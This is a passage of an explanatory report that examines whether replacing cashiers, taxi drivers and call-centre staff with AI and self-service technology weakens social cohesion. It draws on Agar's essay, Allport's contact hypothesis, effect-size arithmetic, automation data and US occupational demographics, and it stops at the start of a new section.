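# Will replacing human service workers with AI weaken social cohesion?

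## The argument and the terms it uses

The argument that AI in service jobs will weaken social cohesion combines an observation about technology with a theory from social psychology. Machines are taking over work in which employees deal directly with the public, such as selling groceries, driving taxis, answering customers' calls and handling applications at a public office. The American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that dealing with members of another group can, in the right circumstances, reduce prejudice against that group. Together, these ideas suggest that automation does harm that figures on wages and jobs don't measure. A *service encounter*, the short exchange between a customer or citizen and the worker who serves them, may be one of the few regular occasions on which people meet someone of another ethnic group, class or political persuasion. That occasion disappears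 when an *AI intermediary* takes over the worker's part or deals with the provider on the customer's behalf.

No study has yet measured the whole sequence from automated service to a less cohesive society. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have measured parts of it, mostly for other purposes, so much of the argument depends on how well their findings can be combined.

### Agar's essay and later versions

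The clearest published version of the claim is philosopher Nicholas Agar's October 2019 commentary for Project Syndicate. He wrote that immigrants and people with little education do much of the work in ride-hailing and retail, and that as machines replace them, contact between classes and between immigrants and natives will disappear too. He calls this contact "involuntary social mixing".

Agar's argument depends heavily on the word "involuntary." He thinks that people need company but also distrust strangers, a trait he traces to forager ancestors who lived in bands of 50 to 100, many of them relatives. Given a choice, people stick with their own kind. Even students at diverse colleges, who say they enjoy meeting new sorts of people, tend to do so. At work people lose that choice, and a passenger or shopper does not pick the driver or clerk either. If that is right, service encounters reach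 the people who would never sign up for a cultural exchange.

Agar gives two examples. The first is Uber, which has a strong motive to automate. It lost $1.8 billion in 2018, and its founder, Travis Kalanick, had looked at a driverless Google prototype in 2013 and seen "margin expansion" in removing the driver. While drivers remain, passengers have a reason to be polite, because drivers rate them and a rude passenger may wait longer for the next car. Polite conversation also sometimes teaches the passenger something. The second example is San Francisco, where store clerks cannot rate the software engineers they serve, but each at least "gets a glimpse of the other". Agar suggests that the engineers may therefore be more likely to vote for a ballot initiative proposing a higher minimum wage or more affordable housing, because they can picture whom it will benefit. Amazon's cashierless Go stores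 would end this contact between clerks and customers.

The two cases depend on different mechanisms. The Uber passenger has *intergroup contact*, which is direct interaction with a member of another group. The engineer may have only *exposure*, which means seeing or being near such a person. Evidence that conversation changes attitudes does not show that exposure does. The engineer's vote also does not require any change in prejudice, since someone can support a higher minimum wage with a particular clerk in mind without thinking differently about the clerk's ethnic group. Agar offers no measurements for either case, but he uses them to argue that governments may one day need to subsidize less efficient human work, much as they subsidize renewable energy.

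Lee-Whiting (2023), in *A rise in self-service technologies may cause a decline*, asks whether opinions on immigration and the minimum wage will shift once customers stop meeting cashiers and fast-food staff, many of them temporary foreign workers. He holds that even fleeting exposure to other groups improves attitudes, but the research he quotes for this concerns face-to-face interaction. He also cites a South African study in which people were more willing to sign a petition for higher taxes on the wealthy when an expensive car stood nearby. Seeing a sign of wealth affected their willingness to sign, presumably without improving their attitudes toward the rich.

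In *Will Artificial Intelligence Make Us Lonelier?*, Cox (2023) discusses weak ties, the slight acquaintance people have with bartenders, delivery drivers and shop staff. He expects AI customer service to leave fewer chances to form them, and mentions a Dutch supermarket chain that opened "chat checkout" lines after it noticed how much elderly customers liked talking to cashiers. His argument doesn't depend on the cashier and the customer coming from different groups, so it applies equally to a village shop where everybody shares one background.

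### The five links

Agar's claim needs five things to be true, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. AI removes encounters. The machine has to replace the part of the job in which worker and customer meet. A shop that installs self-checkouts and moves its cashiers to the aisles to help customers has changed the encounter and may not have removed it.
2. Those encounters cross group lines. Customer and worker must belong to different groups often enough to matter. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, the person behind the counter may well come from the customer's own group.
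3. Contact of that kind lowers prejudice. The evidence has to cover *casual contact*, brief contact between people who are not friends, colleagues or neighbours who know each other. Some service encounters also go badly, and a customer loses those as well when a machine takes over.
4. Losing the contact raises prejudice again. This does not follow from the link before it. Someone who has dealt with immigrant shopkeepers for thirty years may keep the attitudes those years produced, in which case the loss would show up mainly in young people who never had the experience.
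5. The change is large enough to affect politics. A real shift in attitudes can still be too small to alter how people vote, whom they trust or what they will pay taxes for.

The following sections test these links, which requires care with three things that writers on the subject often leave vague: what cohesion is, what sort of contact the theory is about, and how large an effect a given number represents.

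### What social cohesion means

According to *Regimes of Social Cohesion*, policy-makers have invoked social cohesion more and more since the late 1980s out of concern about inequality and diversity. *Reconsidering Social Cohesion* (Chan, To and Chan, 2006) argues that many scholars have used the term loosely. Its definition centres on trust, a sense of belonging and a willingness to participate and help, together with the behaviour that expresses those attitudes. Cohesion in this sense has a horizontal dimension, among the members of a society, and a vertical one, between them and the state.

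Measuring behaviour as well as feelings can change the picture of social cohesion. Chan and Chan (2006) reported the first social cohesion survey in Hong Kong and found that people felt cohesive, but that their record of joining organizations, giving and helping did not match that feeling. On the vertical dimension, people trusted the bodies that administer justice much more than the executive branch of government. An automated checkout is relevant to the horizontal dimension, while an automated benefits office may be relevant to both.

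In this report, social cohesion means trust, a sense of belonging and willingness to cooperate among the members of a society. It covers relations between groups as well as within them, because two hostile communities can each have plenty of trust among their own members.

Social cohesion is distinct from loneliness, prejudice and affective polarization. Loneliness is an individual's distress at having less company than they want. A person with a close family may never feel lonely and still loathe everyone outside their own community, so research showing that a chat with a barista improves someone's mood does not establish that such chats strengthen cohesion. Prejudice, as FORRT's open textbook *Intergroup Contact Theory* defines it, is an unfavourable view of a group and the people in it, which often comes from stereotypes and not from having met them. Prejudice can damage cohesion, but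 people who lose a prejudice may still not trust or help members of that group. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of supporters of the opposing party. Customers can often hear a cashier's accent but seldom learn how the cashier votes, so an encounter that reduced ethnic prejudice could easily leave partisan hostility unchanged.

### Allport's conditions at the checkout

Allport's contact hypothesis holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status in the situation, pursue common goals and cooperate, and when authorities, law or custom support the contact. He did not think that contact alone was enough. *Intergroup contact* (Hewstone, 2003) quotes his reply to the idea that merely assembling people without regard to race or religion would destroy stereotypes: "the case is not so simple". *Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew, 1998) explains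 what each condition requires. The conditions can be applied to a supermarket checkout where a customer from the majority meets a cashier from an immigrant family.

Equal status means equality within the situation, which both sides must expect and perceive. A checkout meets this condition poorly because the customer chooses, pays and can complain to the manager, while the cashier follows a script. If the customer also earns more, the two are unequal outside the shop as well, and both already know it. Pettigrew cites research in which contact with outgroup members of lower status had negative effects, although a study of racially mixed high schools found that the status pupils brought with them mattered less than their status within the school.

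Common goals require active effort, and the usual example is a mixed sports team whose members need one another to win. A customer and a cashier both want the groceries paid for without fuss, but neither has to work hard for it, and the exchange is over in two minutes. Cooperation requires that they depend on each other and do not compete. They do so in a limited sense, since the customer unloads and packs while the cashier scans, but either could do the same with anybody.

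Of the conditions, the checkout best meets support from authority, because the employer requires courtesy and greetings are customary. But a customer who knows that the job requires friendliness may attribute it to the job rather than the cashier.

A service encounter therefore differs from the kind of contact Allport had in mind, and he expected little of superficial contact in general. He thought it could even increase prejudice by making stereotypes easier to call up, according to the summary in *Sibling Relation, Ethnic Prejudice, Direct and Indirect Contact*. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal had reached much the same view in his study of race in the United States, *An American Dilemma* (1944). He wrote that people in casual contact have no occasion to regard each other as individuals, only as members of a group, so the main effect is to strengthen stereotypes. This is nearly the opposite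 of Agar's position. Myrdal did allow exceptions, such as a well-dressed, well-mannered Black customer in a Northern restaurant, who he thought was likely to weaken white stereotypes. But that exception worked by showing white people someone whose position contradicted their expectations, and an immigrant at a till or behind a wheel may confirm them.

Studies of housing and neighbourhoods give the doubters some support. Pettigrew describes research on public housing in the 1950s in which a third of the white tenants who only exchanged greetings with Black neighbours developed favourable racial attitudes, compared with half of those who held conversations and three quarters of those who interacted in several ways. Tenants who were already friendlier may also have been readier to talk, so contact may not explain all of the difference. In surveys of more than 3,800 people in four West European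 countries in 1988, living in a mixed neighbourhood made people more likely to have a friend from another group, and such friendships were linked to lower prejudice, but living in a mixed neighbourhood had no direct relationship with prejudice.

The case for service encounters is stronger than Allport's conditions suggest. Pettigrew also lists four processes through which contact works: learning about the other group, changing one's behaviour, forming emotional ties, and reassessing one's own group. A checkout offers little chance to learn about another group or form ties with its members, but it has more promise as a way to change behaviour. People who repeatedly act politely towards members of another group, preferably in varied settings, may bring their attitudes into line with their conduct, and repetition makes the encounters feel comfortable. Few kinds of contact happen as often, or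 in as many places, as buying things. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006), which pooled 515 studies, found that Allport's conditions strengthen the effect of contact but are not essential to it.

Social psychologists tend to doubt that mundane, superficial contact has much effect, while geographers, anthropologists and sociologists are less sceptical, according to *The habitual, spatial and temporal conditions of everyday youth intergroup contact* (2026). People also differ in what they count as contact. In interviews for *Variations in subjective definitions of everyday situations as intergroup contact* (2020), a young Chinese woman described meeting a stern-looking German stranger on a train as a positive experience of contact, whereas a Bulgarian woman did not think of life with her Czech boyfriend as contact. Answers to surveys that ask people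 how much contact they have will reflect these different definitions.

Agar's claim also requires *generalization*, the spread of a changed attitude from the person met to that person's whole group. A passenger who likes one Somali driver has to end up thinking better of Somalis. Pettigrew cites an analysis by two cognitive psychologists who concluded that people revise a stereotype only when the behaviour that contradicts it is stark, occurs often and in many situations, and comes from people who seem typical of their group. The passenger might see a pleasant driver as an exception, or might not think of the driver as Somali at all.

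### Reading the effect sizes

Researchers have measured prejudice in many ways, from agreement with hostile statements to how far from a Black or a white examiner children placed felt shapes. To compare such results, they use the standard deviation (σ), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. In *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) take the difference in average scores between people who had contact with an outgroup and a control group who did not, and divide it by the control group's σ. If people rate an outgroup from 0 to 100 and σ is 25 points, an effect of 0.1σ is 2.5 points. For a yes/no question on which opinion splits evenly, σ is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so an effect of 0.1σ is 5 percentage points.

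Other studies report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two things vary together. Pettigrew and Tropp found an average correlation of about −0.21 between contact and prejudice, so people with more contact tended to have less prejudice. Squaring −0.21 gives 0.044, which means contact accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in prejudice.

A formula turns r, without its sign, into a difference d in units of σ:

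d = 2r/√(1 − r²)

If half of people have contact and half have none, the two halves are two standard deviations apart on contact. Each standard deviation of contact goes with r standard deviations less prejudice, so the gap in prejudice between the halves is 2r, or 0.42. Dividing this by √(1 − r²), the spread of prejudice within each half (0.978), gives about 0.43σ. If prejudice follows a bell curve, the middle person in the contact half is then less prejudiced than about two thirds of the other half. The same calculation gives about 0.60σ for contact in programmes designed around Allport's conditions and 0.42σ for other contact.

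These conversions are approximate. Most of the studies were surveys or field studies that did not divide people into two equal halves, and Pustejovsky (2014), in *Converting from d to r to z*, points out that published guidance on such conversions conflicts and that the right formula depends on the study's design. Converting a correlation also does not show that contact caused the difference. Prejudiced people avoid contact, so some of the 0.43σ may reflect who seeks out other groups rather than the effect of meeting them.

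## Which service encounters AI is replacing

Agar's argument starts from the claim that machines are removing encounters between customers and workers. By late 2026, this has clearly happened in some services but barely in others. North American shoppers check out about a third of grocery purchases themselves, robotaxis carry a tiny fraction of ride-hailing passengers, and bots answer calls and chats that customer-service staff used to handle. Much of this equipment is older than current AI, and some of it removes far more contact than the rest.

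### Three kinds of replacement

In *face-to-face replacement*, a machine replaces a worker whom the customer would have met in person. A robotaxi is the clearest case, because the passenger rides alone instead of spending the whole trip within a metre of a driver they could hear and talk to. The passenger loses even exposure to the driver, as well as the chance of a conversation.

*Remote replacement* happens when a bot takes over from a worker on the phone or in a chat window. Customers lose a conversation, sometimes a longer one than they would have at a checkout, but they never saw the worker. They may hear an accent on the phone, but they often learn nothing about an agent's background from a typed chat, so replacing chat agents removes little intergroup contact.

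With an *added intermediary*, the worker stays and an app or AI agent comes between worker and customer. Somebody still cooks the burger or picks the groceries, but the customer orders through a screen. The customer may still meet a worker when the order is handed over at a counter or doorstep, or may meet no one if the courier leaves the bag outside. Employment figures don't measure this loss, because a restaurant can keep all its staff while its customers stop talking to them.

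### What had gone before current AI

Shops have been reducing contact between customers and staff for more than a century. Grocery customers once gave a list to a clerk, who measured and packed the goods. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025), a study of American cashiers, describes how Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly in 1916, where customers took packaged goods from the shelves themselves. Cash machines, which date from 1967, similarly let bank customers withdraw money without a teller. American retailers first tried self-checkout in the 1990s, and the share of supermarkets offering it rose from 6 percent in 1999 to 38 percent in 2003.

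*Stats and Facts from FMI's Signature Operations Benchmarking Report* (Markenson, 2026) has the newest figures from FMI, the food retailers' trade association: about 60 percent of grocery transactions go through ordinary cashier lanes and one third through self-checkout. FMI (2026) drew on a questionnaire completed by 70 US and Canadian companies and on public filings, which together represent over 42,000 stores. An earlier industry measure that Moradi and colleagues cite put self-checkout at 29 percent of transactions when 96 percent of US grocery stores had it. If the two measures are comparable, growth has been slow lately. Transaction counts also overstate the loss of contact, because people with a few items tend to use the machines while people with full trolleys tend to go to a cashier. Staffed lanes probably still account for well over 60 percent of the minutes shoppers spend at a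 checkout.

Online shopping removes the store visit as well as the cashier. FMI found that 80 percent of food retailers sell online, up from roughly 50 percent before the COVID-19 pandemic. Another FMI (2026) report, with the research company NielsenIQ, attributes nearly three quarters of the growth in grocery spending to e-commerce. Still, 94 percent of shoppers bought groceries both online and in stores in 2025.

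An ordinary self-checkout machine has a scanner, a scale and a touchscreen, and the customer does the work, so it doesn't need a language model. Some newer machines use cameras and computer vision to check what people bag. Food retailers otherwise use AI mostly out of customers' sight. According to Markenson, nearly a third use it for tasks such as choosing stock and setting prices.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3,106,300 cashier jobs in 2025 and expects 200,600 fewer by 2035, a fall of 6 percent that would leave about 2.9 million. It attributes the decline to online sales and to technology such as self-service checkouts. The fall could be larger than projected, because the bureau's staff generally adjust conservatively for emerging technologies, according to its *Employment Projections* (2026).

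If losing checkout encounters damages social cohesion, the damage should have begun long before chatbots, and it should show up in places that adopted self-service early. In that case, AI could not have caused all of it.

### Robotaxis

Robotaxis are the case in which AI itself is clearly replacing human drivers, and they have grown quickly. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Its service had reached 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

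Waymo's growth seems to have slowed since the spring. FutureSearch, which tracks Waymo's statements, notes that a spokesperson still cited "over half a million trips each week" on 17 November, and that Alphabet left a weekly number out of its last two earnings calls. California's regulator publishes better data. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses it to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That is 50 percent more than a year earlier but only about 8 percent above the April peak.

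Waymo's half a million rides a week is still a small number compared with human-driven services. Uber logged 3.5 billion trips in the third quarter of 2025, or about 270 million a week (Fortune, 2025). That is roughly 540 Uber trips for every Waymo ride, though Uber's total covers many countries and includes deliveries. Waymo's share of rides is much higher in the areas where it operates. Los Angeles ride-hailing drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data company Gridwise reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The timing fits replacement, though other things may have changed in the city too.

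A robotaxi ride does not always replace a conversation with a driver. Some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, with no contact, and others would have taken a bus among many strangers. Waymo's remote staff do not make up for the missing driver, because they help the car rather than the passenger. Hubbard calculates that they stepped in about four times per 100 California rides in the third quarter.

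### Restaurants and hotels

No regulator collects comparable records for restaurants and hotels, so the evidence there is less complete and comes from individual chains. Touchscreen ordering kiosks, which spread through fast food in the 2010s, put a machine between customers and the kitchen staff, who remain. Voice AI at the drive-through replaces the conversation over the loudspeaker, which was already remote, while a worker still hands the food through the window. McDonald's ended a trial of such a system with IBM at more than 100 restaurants in 2024. Taco Bell had voice AI taking orders at over 500 drive-throughs by August 2025.

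The Henn na Hotel in Japan opened in 2015 with robots at the front desk, but by 2019 it had retired more than half of its 243 robots, partly because they made extra work for the staff. Big chains have mostly kept their receptionists instead, but let guests skip the front desk by checking in and unlocking their rooms with a phone.

### Call centres

AI's effect on employment is clearest among workers whom customers never see. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,666,000 customer service representatives in 2025 and projects 141,800 fewer by 2035, a fall of 5 percent. Its projection for cashiers is similar, but the explanation differs. The bureau's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* lists customer service representatives among the occupations for which it expects AI to limit demand.

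The decline may already be faster than forecast. The Daily Herald, using a different Bureau data series, reported that employment of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025. That is nearly as many jobs as the Bureau expects the occupation to lose in the following ten years. The newspaper treated AI as a possible contributor, but employers can also move such work abroad, so the whole fall can't be attributed to AI. Older technology is also reducing service jobs. The Bureau projects that employment of telephone operators will fall by nearly 28 percent, and TechInformed notes that it attributes this decline to automated phone systems.

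Employers describe a more gradual change. Gartner (2025), a business research company, surveyed 321 heads of customer service in October 2025 and found that 20 percent had cut staff because of AI, while 55 percent had kept staff numbers steady and handled more customers. By April 2026, 31 percent had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027, according to Gartner (2026). This figure includes planned layoffs, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 20 percent. Leaving vacancies unfilled was more common than layoffs, at 63 percent.

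If a company keeps its agents and a bot takes all the extra calls, customers have as many conversations with agents as before, but those conversations make up a smaller share of all calls. Staffing figures alone can miss this change. Most of the contact was already remote, so replacing agents matters less to Agar's claim than replacing taxi drivers, even though AI has replaced more agents.

### Agents that shop and book

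Some software goes further than the app and acts for the customer. Google demonstrated an early version in 2018 with Duplex, an automated voice that telephones a restaurant and books a table. The worker who answers talks to a machine instead of the customer. Agar worries mainly about what customers learn from workers, but an immigrant who takes bookings also loses an exchange with a member of the majority. Newer AI agents usually work through websites. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting American users buy from sellers on Etsy, the online marketplace, inside ChatGPT.

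An AI agent that fills an online shopping basket removes almost no human contact, because its user had already stopped going to the shop. Agents could remove more if they lead people to order online what they would otherwise have bought in person. For example, someone who would have walked to the corner shop for milk and batteries may instead have an agent order them from a warehouse for delivery.

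### What self-checkout does to the cashier's job

When a machine only partly replaces a worker, the nature of the remaining encounters can change. Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 US states who had all worked at both ordinary tills and self-checkout in the same store. They call self-checkout *pseudo-automation*, because untrained, unpaid customers take over the cashier's work and an employee has to supervise them.

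A cashier at an ordinary till serves one customer at a time, while a self-checkout attendant watches four or more machines. Most shoppers who have no trouble at self-checkout leave without speaking to anyone. Those who do talk to the attendant nearly always do so because of a problem. The scale has registered an unexpected weight, a bottle of wine requires proof of age, or the attendant suspects theft. When one grocery cashier went over to remove some wrongly scanned lemons and asked about two unpaid items in the shopper's bag, the shopper swore at length. Another cashier disliked having to watch shoppers, which felt "stalky".

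The cashiers kept the peace in two ways. They blamed the machine, which let a shopper who had failed to pay save face. An attendant at a dollar store said that customers then tended to reply "Stupid computers". They also offered suspected thieves constant help, asking whether they had found everything and what they were building with all those tools. Blaming the machine is relevant to contact theory because it briefly gives worker and customer something to blame together, which an ordinary checkout does not, although it repairs an encounter that has already gone wrong.

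As customers with small baskets moved to self-checkout, cashiers at the remaining staffed lanes got the very large orders, which they processed while managers timed them and a queue watched. A cashier scanning and bagging against the clock has little attention to spare for conversation, even though these transactions take longer.

The interviews suggest that self-checkout leaves fewer encounters and makes a larger share of them unpleasant. The second change could matter as much to Agar's argument as the first if bad encounters shape attitudes more than bland ones. The sample is small and contains only workers, nearly all of them still in the job. The researchers recruited some of the first ten through a workers' rights group and an online forum for retail staff, where complaints are to be expected, but they heard nothing meaningfully different from twelve more they recruited through Facebook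 advertisements. Moradi and colleagues also cite a survey by Eom and Schneider in which workers at stores with self-checkout reported more rudeness from customers than workers at stores without it. Neither study measured shoppers' attitudes toward the workers or toward any group the workers belonged to.

### Firms that changed course

Amazon's cashierless shops, Agar's own example, no longer exist. In January 2026 the company announced that it would close its Amazon Fresh stores and its Amazon Go stores, of which 14 remained (Fortune, 2026). In April 2024 it had already removed Just Walk Out from its US Fresh stores, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Amazon retreats in grocery with Fresh and Go closures* (2026). Just Walk Out uses cameras and sensors to charge shoppers as they leave. The shops had always relied on human labour. Moradi and colleagues recount that Go stores employed people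 to stock shelves and answer questions. They also recount a report by The Information that about 1,000 workers in India had to review some 70 percent of Just Walk Out transactions in 2022. Amazon disputed this and described the work as ordinary AI data labelling.

Other companies still use the technology. Amazon counts more than 360 such locations in five countries, including a hospital cafeteria and a sports arena, and it has put the system in the breakrooms of more than 40 of its own North American warehouses. American Banker's *Amazon changes course on its checkout-free tech* reports that checkout-free shopping has not become mainstream and that demand has come from sports and transport venues. Buying a drink at half-time is rather different from using the same neighbourhood shop every week. Amazon said it closed its shops because they lacked a distinctive experience and the right economics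 for expansion. It did not say that customers had missed cashiers, and it plans both to open more than 100 new Whole Foods shops and to speed up home delivery.

Other retailers have pulled back from self-checkout mainly because of theft. Target, Walmart and Dollar General have all reduced its availability, often citing losses, and Target limited its remaining lanes to ten items, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Self-Checkout Solutions Offer Convenience and Efficiency*. Retail Customer Experience describes research in which losses rose as more transactions went through self-service, and lists active supervision by staff among the remedies. Shops that follow this advice bring workers back to guard against theft, which Moradi's cashiers found the most hostile part of the job.

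Customer service has seen reversals as well. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, then started recruiting people again in 2025 after its chief executive conceded that quality had suffered. Gartner (2026), which sells advice to these employers, predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under other job titles. Even if that happens, the rehired agents would restore remote contact but not face-to-face contact.

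Dutch supermarkets offer a rare case of a business that set out to restore conversation for its own sake. According to Inside Retail, the chat checkouts that Cox mentions began in 2019 and later spread to 200 stores, some with a corner where locals could have a coffee. The checkouts may well help with loneliness, but shoppers have to choose the slower lane, and Agar's argument depends on contact that people do not choose.

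### Rules on staffing and on reaching a human

Some governments require certain businesses to keep workers present. New Jersey has banned self-service fuel pumps since 1949, so its drivers still deal with an attendant. In August 2025, Long Beach, California, passed an ordinance requiring supermarkets and pharmacies to assign one employee to every three self-checkout machines and to keep at least one regular checkout lane open. Supporters mostly cited theft and staff safety. The ordinance guarantees that shoppers will see a worker, but it puts many of those workers in the supervising role that Moradi and colleagues describe.

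Some laws give customers a right to human involvement in automated service. Spain adopted a customer-service law in December 2025 that forbids large companies from relying on automated answering alone and entitles callers to speak to a person. The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, gives people the right to human intervention when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan or a welfare benefit. A company can comply by having an employee review the file without speaking to the person affected.

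A right to reach a human protects people who need help or want company, but people content with the bot never use it. If Agar is right that people stick with others like themselves when given the choice, only rules like New Jersey's, which remove the choice, would preserve the encounters he cares about. Those rules make the service slower or more expensive for everyone.

### Human service as a paid extra

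Some writers expect human attention to become a luxury. Arslanagic-Wakefield, in *Artificial intelligence could turn human contact into a prerogative of the wealthy*, contrasts her struggle to get past her bank's automated voices with the service she supposes clients get at Coutts, a private bank that asks for £1 million in investable assets. She also compares Woebot, a free therapy chatbot, with human therapists who charge £60 to £100 an hour, and notes that parents pay a little over £10,000 a year for a British school that keeps technology out of the classroom. Her essay is an opinion piece and gives no data on who gets human service. Her examples also concern long relationships with professionals, whereas Agar writes about brief contact with drivers and clerks.

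Everyday services give little sign of the same pattern so far. A staffed grocery lane costs the shopper no more than a machine. Some taxi customers pay extra within a driverless service, though not necessarily to avoid drivers. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) describes an invitation-only membership, started in June 2026, that gives frequent riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix priority matching and other perks. The fee buys convenience in a service that is already driverless, so it does not show that riders pay to avoid drivers. Waymo's advertising appeals more directly to a wish to avoid them. *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis* (Chemello, 2026) criticizes a campaign based on the expectation that women will feel safer in a car with no driver. A passenger who has felt threatened by a driver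 benefits from losing the encounter, and her attitudes to the driver's group may be better without it.

Whether richer or poorer people lose more contact with service workers matters for Agar's claim. If richer people kept human service and poorer people got bots, software engineers would still meet the workers who serve them, and the customers who lost contact would often live closer to those workers anyway. If richer people used robotaxis and home delivery to avoid contact, the gap Agar fears between engineers and clerks would widen.

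## Who meets whom in service encounters

Replacing a cashier with a machine ends contact between groups only if the cashier and the customer come from different groups. Agar assumes they usually do. For ethnicity in the United States, he is roughly right on a national average. But customers choose where they shop, and many people don't regard being served in a shop as contact.

### The people behind the counter

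The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* gives the make-up of each American occupation in 2025. No comparable table covers customers, so the best available substitute is the Bureau's totals for the whole workforce outside agriculture. These totals leave out children, pensioners and people without jobs, who are also customers.

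| Occupation | White (%) | Black (%) | Asian (%) | Hispanic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers outside agriculture | 75.5 | 12.9 | 7.6 | 19.9 |
| Cashiers | 70.4 | 17.2 | 7.1 | 26.2 |
| Fast-food and counter workers | 72.9 | 13.9 | 7.3 | 26.9 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 76.2 | 11.9 | 6.4 | 27.9 |
| Hotel desk clerks | 69.8 | 16.2 | 9.6 | 25.0 |
| Couriers and messengers | 68.8 | 21.2 | 4.8 | 27.8 |
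| Customer service representatives | 71.8 | 17.7 | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Interviewers for government benefits | 52.7 | 36.0 | 3.9 | 20.9 |
| Software developers | 51.9 | 5.4 | 39.8 | 6.1 |

The rows add up to more than 100 because Hispanic workers can be of any race.

Most service occupations differ only moderately from the workforce as a whole in ethnic makeup. Among cashiers, 70.4 percent are white and 26.2 percent are Hispanic. If every Hispanic cashier also counted as white, 44.2 percent of cashiers would be white and not Hispanic, and a white, non-Hispanic customer who met cashiers at random would face someone from another ethnic group 56 percent of the time. If no Hispanic cashier counted as white, the figure would be about 30 percent. The true figure is probably closer to 56 percent, since most Hispanic workers give their race as white in these surveys. The upper limit for the whole workforce,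 calculated the same way, is 44 percent, so cashiers are somewhat more ethnically mixed than workers in general.

Customers from minorities are more likely than white customers to meet a cashier from another group. A Black customer who met cashiers at random would meet one who isn't Black 83 percent of the time. Black customers would therefore lose more encounters with other groups per shopping trip than white customers if cashiers were replaced, although Agar writes mainly about what the majority learns.

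The table supports his San Francisco example fairly well. About one software developer in twenty is Black and one in sixteen is Hispanic, so a developer has few colleagues from either group. Cashiers are three times as likely as developers to be Black and four times as likely to be Hispanic. More than a third of the people who interview applicants for government programmes are Black, so automating that work would remove proportionally more contact with Black workers than automating shops would.

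Hispanic people make up a larger share of restaurant staff in the kitchen, where customers rarely see them, than at the front. They are 39 percent of cooks and 35 percent of dishwashers, but 24 percent of hosts and 19 percent of bartenders. A customer who orders at a kiosk loses contact with the front staff, who resemble the general workforce more closely than kitchen staff do.

These figures cover one country and record ethnicity rather than birthplace. A Hispanic cashier may come from a family that has lived in Texas for generations, so the table can't confirm Agar's claim about immigrants. It also doesn't cover income or politics. An engineer who buys lunch from a counter worker almost certainly meets someone who earns less, but many of the worker's other customers earn no more than the worker.

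### Who goes to which shop

National averages would describe real encounters only if customers and workers met at random. In *Mobility patterns are associated with experienced income segregation in large US cities*, Moro, Calacci and colleagues (2021) used phone locations to measure how far encounters depart from random mixing. Their data covered 4.5 million phones in 11 American metropolitan areas between October 2016 and March 2017, and 1.1 million places, such as shops, offices and museums, from a commercial directory.

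The researchers took a phone's usual location between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. as its owner's home, and assigned the owner the median household income of the surrounding few streets. They then divided each city's phone owners into four income groups of equal size. For every place, they calculated the share of all the time spent there that came from each group, and combined the four shares into a segregation score:

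S = ⅔ × (|t₁ − ¼| + |t₂ − ¼| + |t₃ − ¼| + |t₄ − ¼|)

Here t₁ to t₄ are the four groups' shares of the total time spent at a place. A place where each group accounts for a quarter of the time scores 0, and a place that only one group visits scores 1.

The method keeps any stay between five minutes and a day, so the score would count a cashier's shift as well as a shopping trip. If a delicatessen's customers all came from the richest quarter of the city, its staff all came from the poorest, and staff accounted for 30 percent of the time spent there, the shares would be 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.7. The score would be ⅔ × (0.05 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.45) = 0.67, and it would rise to 1 if machines replaced the staff. Such a shop brings two classes together at the counter even though its customers all come from one, and automation would end that mixing. The published scores don't separate staff from customers,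 so we can't tell from them how common such shops are.

Grocery stores were among the more segregated places, while museums, arts venues and airports were among the more mixed. Moro and colleagues think this is because people buy groceries close to home, where their neighbours have similar incomes. But location alone did not determine segregation, since a mixed place could be across the street from a highly segregated one. The kind of place explained 18 percent of the variation in segregation scores, and the distance people travelled explained 15 percent.

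People also spent most of their time in a few places. Measuring whom a person was exposed to at their ten most visited places gave almost the same result as measuring it across all their places, and those regular places were about 14 percent more segregated than the rest. Pettigrew's account of behaviour change suggests that polite but superficial contact has its effect through repetition. If so, the encounters that matter most, because they repeat most often, are somewhat less likely to cross class lines.

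Nilforoshan and colleagues, in *Human mobility networks reveal increased segregation in large cities* (2022), approximated meetings by finding phones that came near each other at about the same time. They found 1.6 billion such events among 9.6 million Americans. They estimated each person's economic standing from the rental value of their home, then calculated the correlation between a person's standing and the average standing of the people they crossed paths with. This correlation would be 0 if rich and poor mixed at random. It was 67 percent higher in the ten largest metropolitan areas than in areas with fewer than 100,000 residents. They suggest this is because a big city has enough customers to support separate restaurants and shops for each income group, whereas in a small town everyone uses the same ones.

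That finding qualifies the word "involuntary" in Agar's argument. Shoppers choose the shop, though not the cashier, and a large city has more shops where they can be among people like themselves. Robotaxis began in large cities, where people already had the most choice of this kind. Ride-hailing may be an exception, because the app usually assigns the driver.

### Sharing a place and dealing with each other

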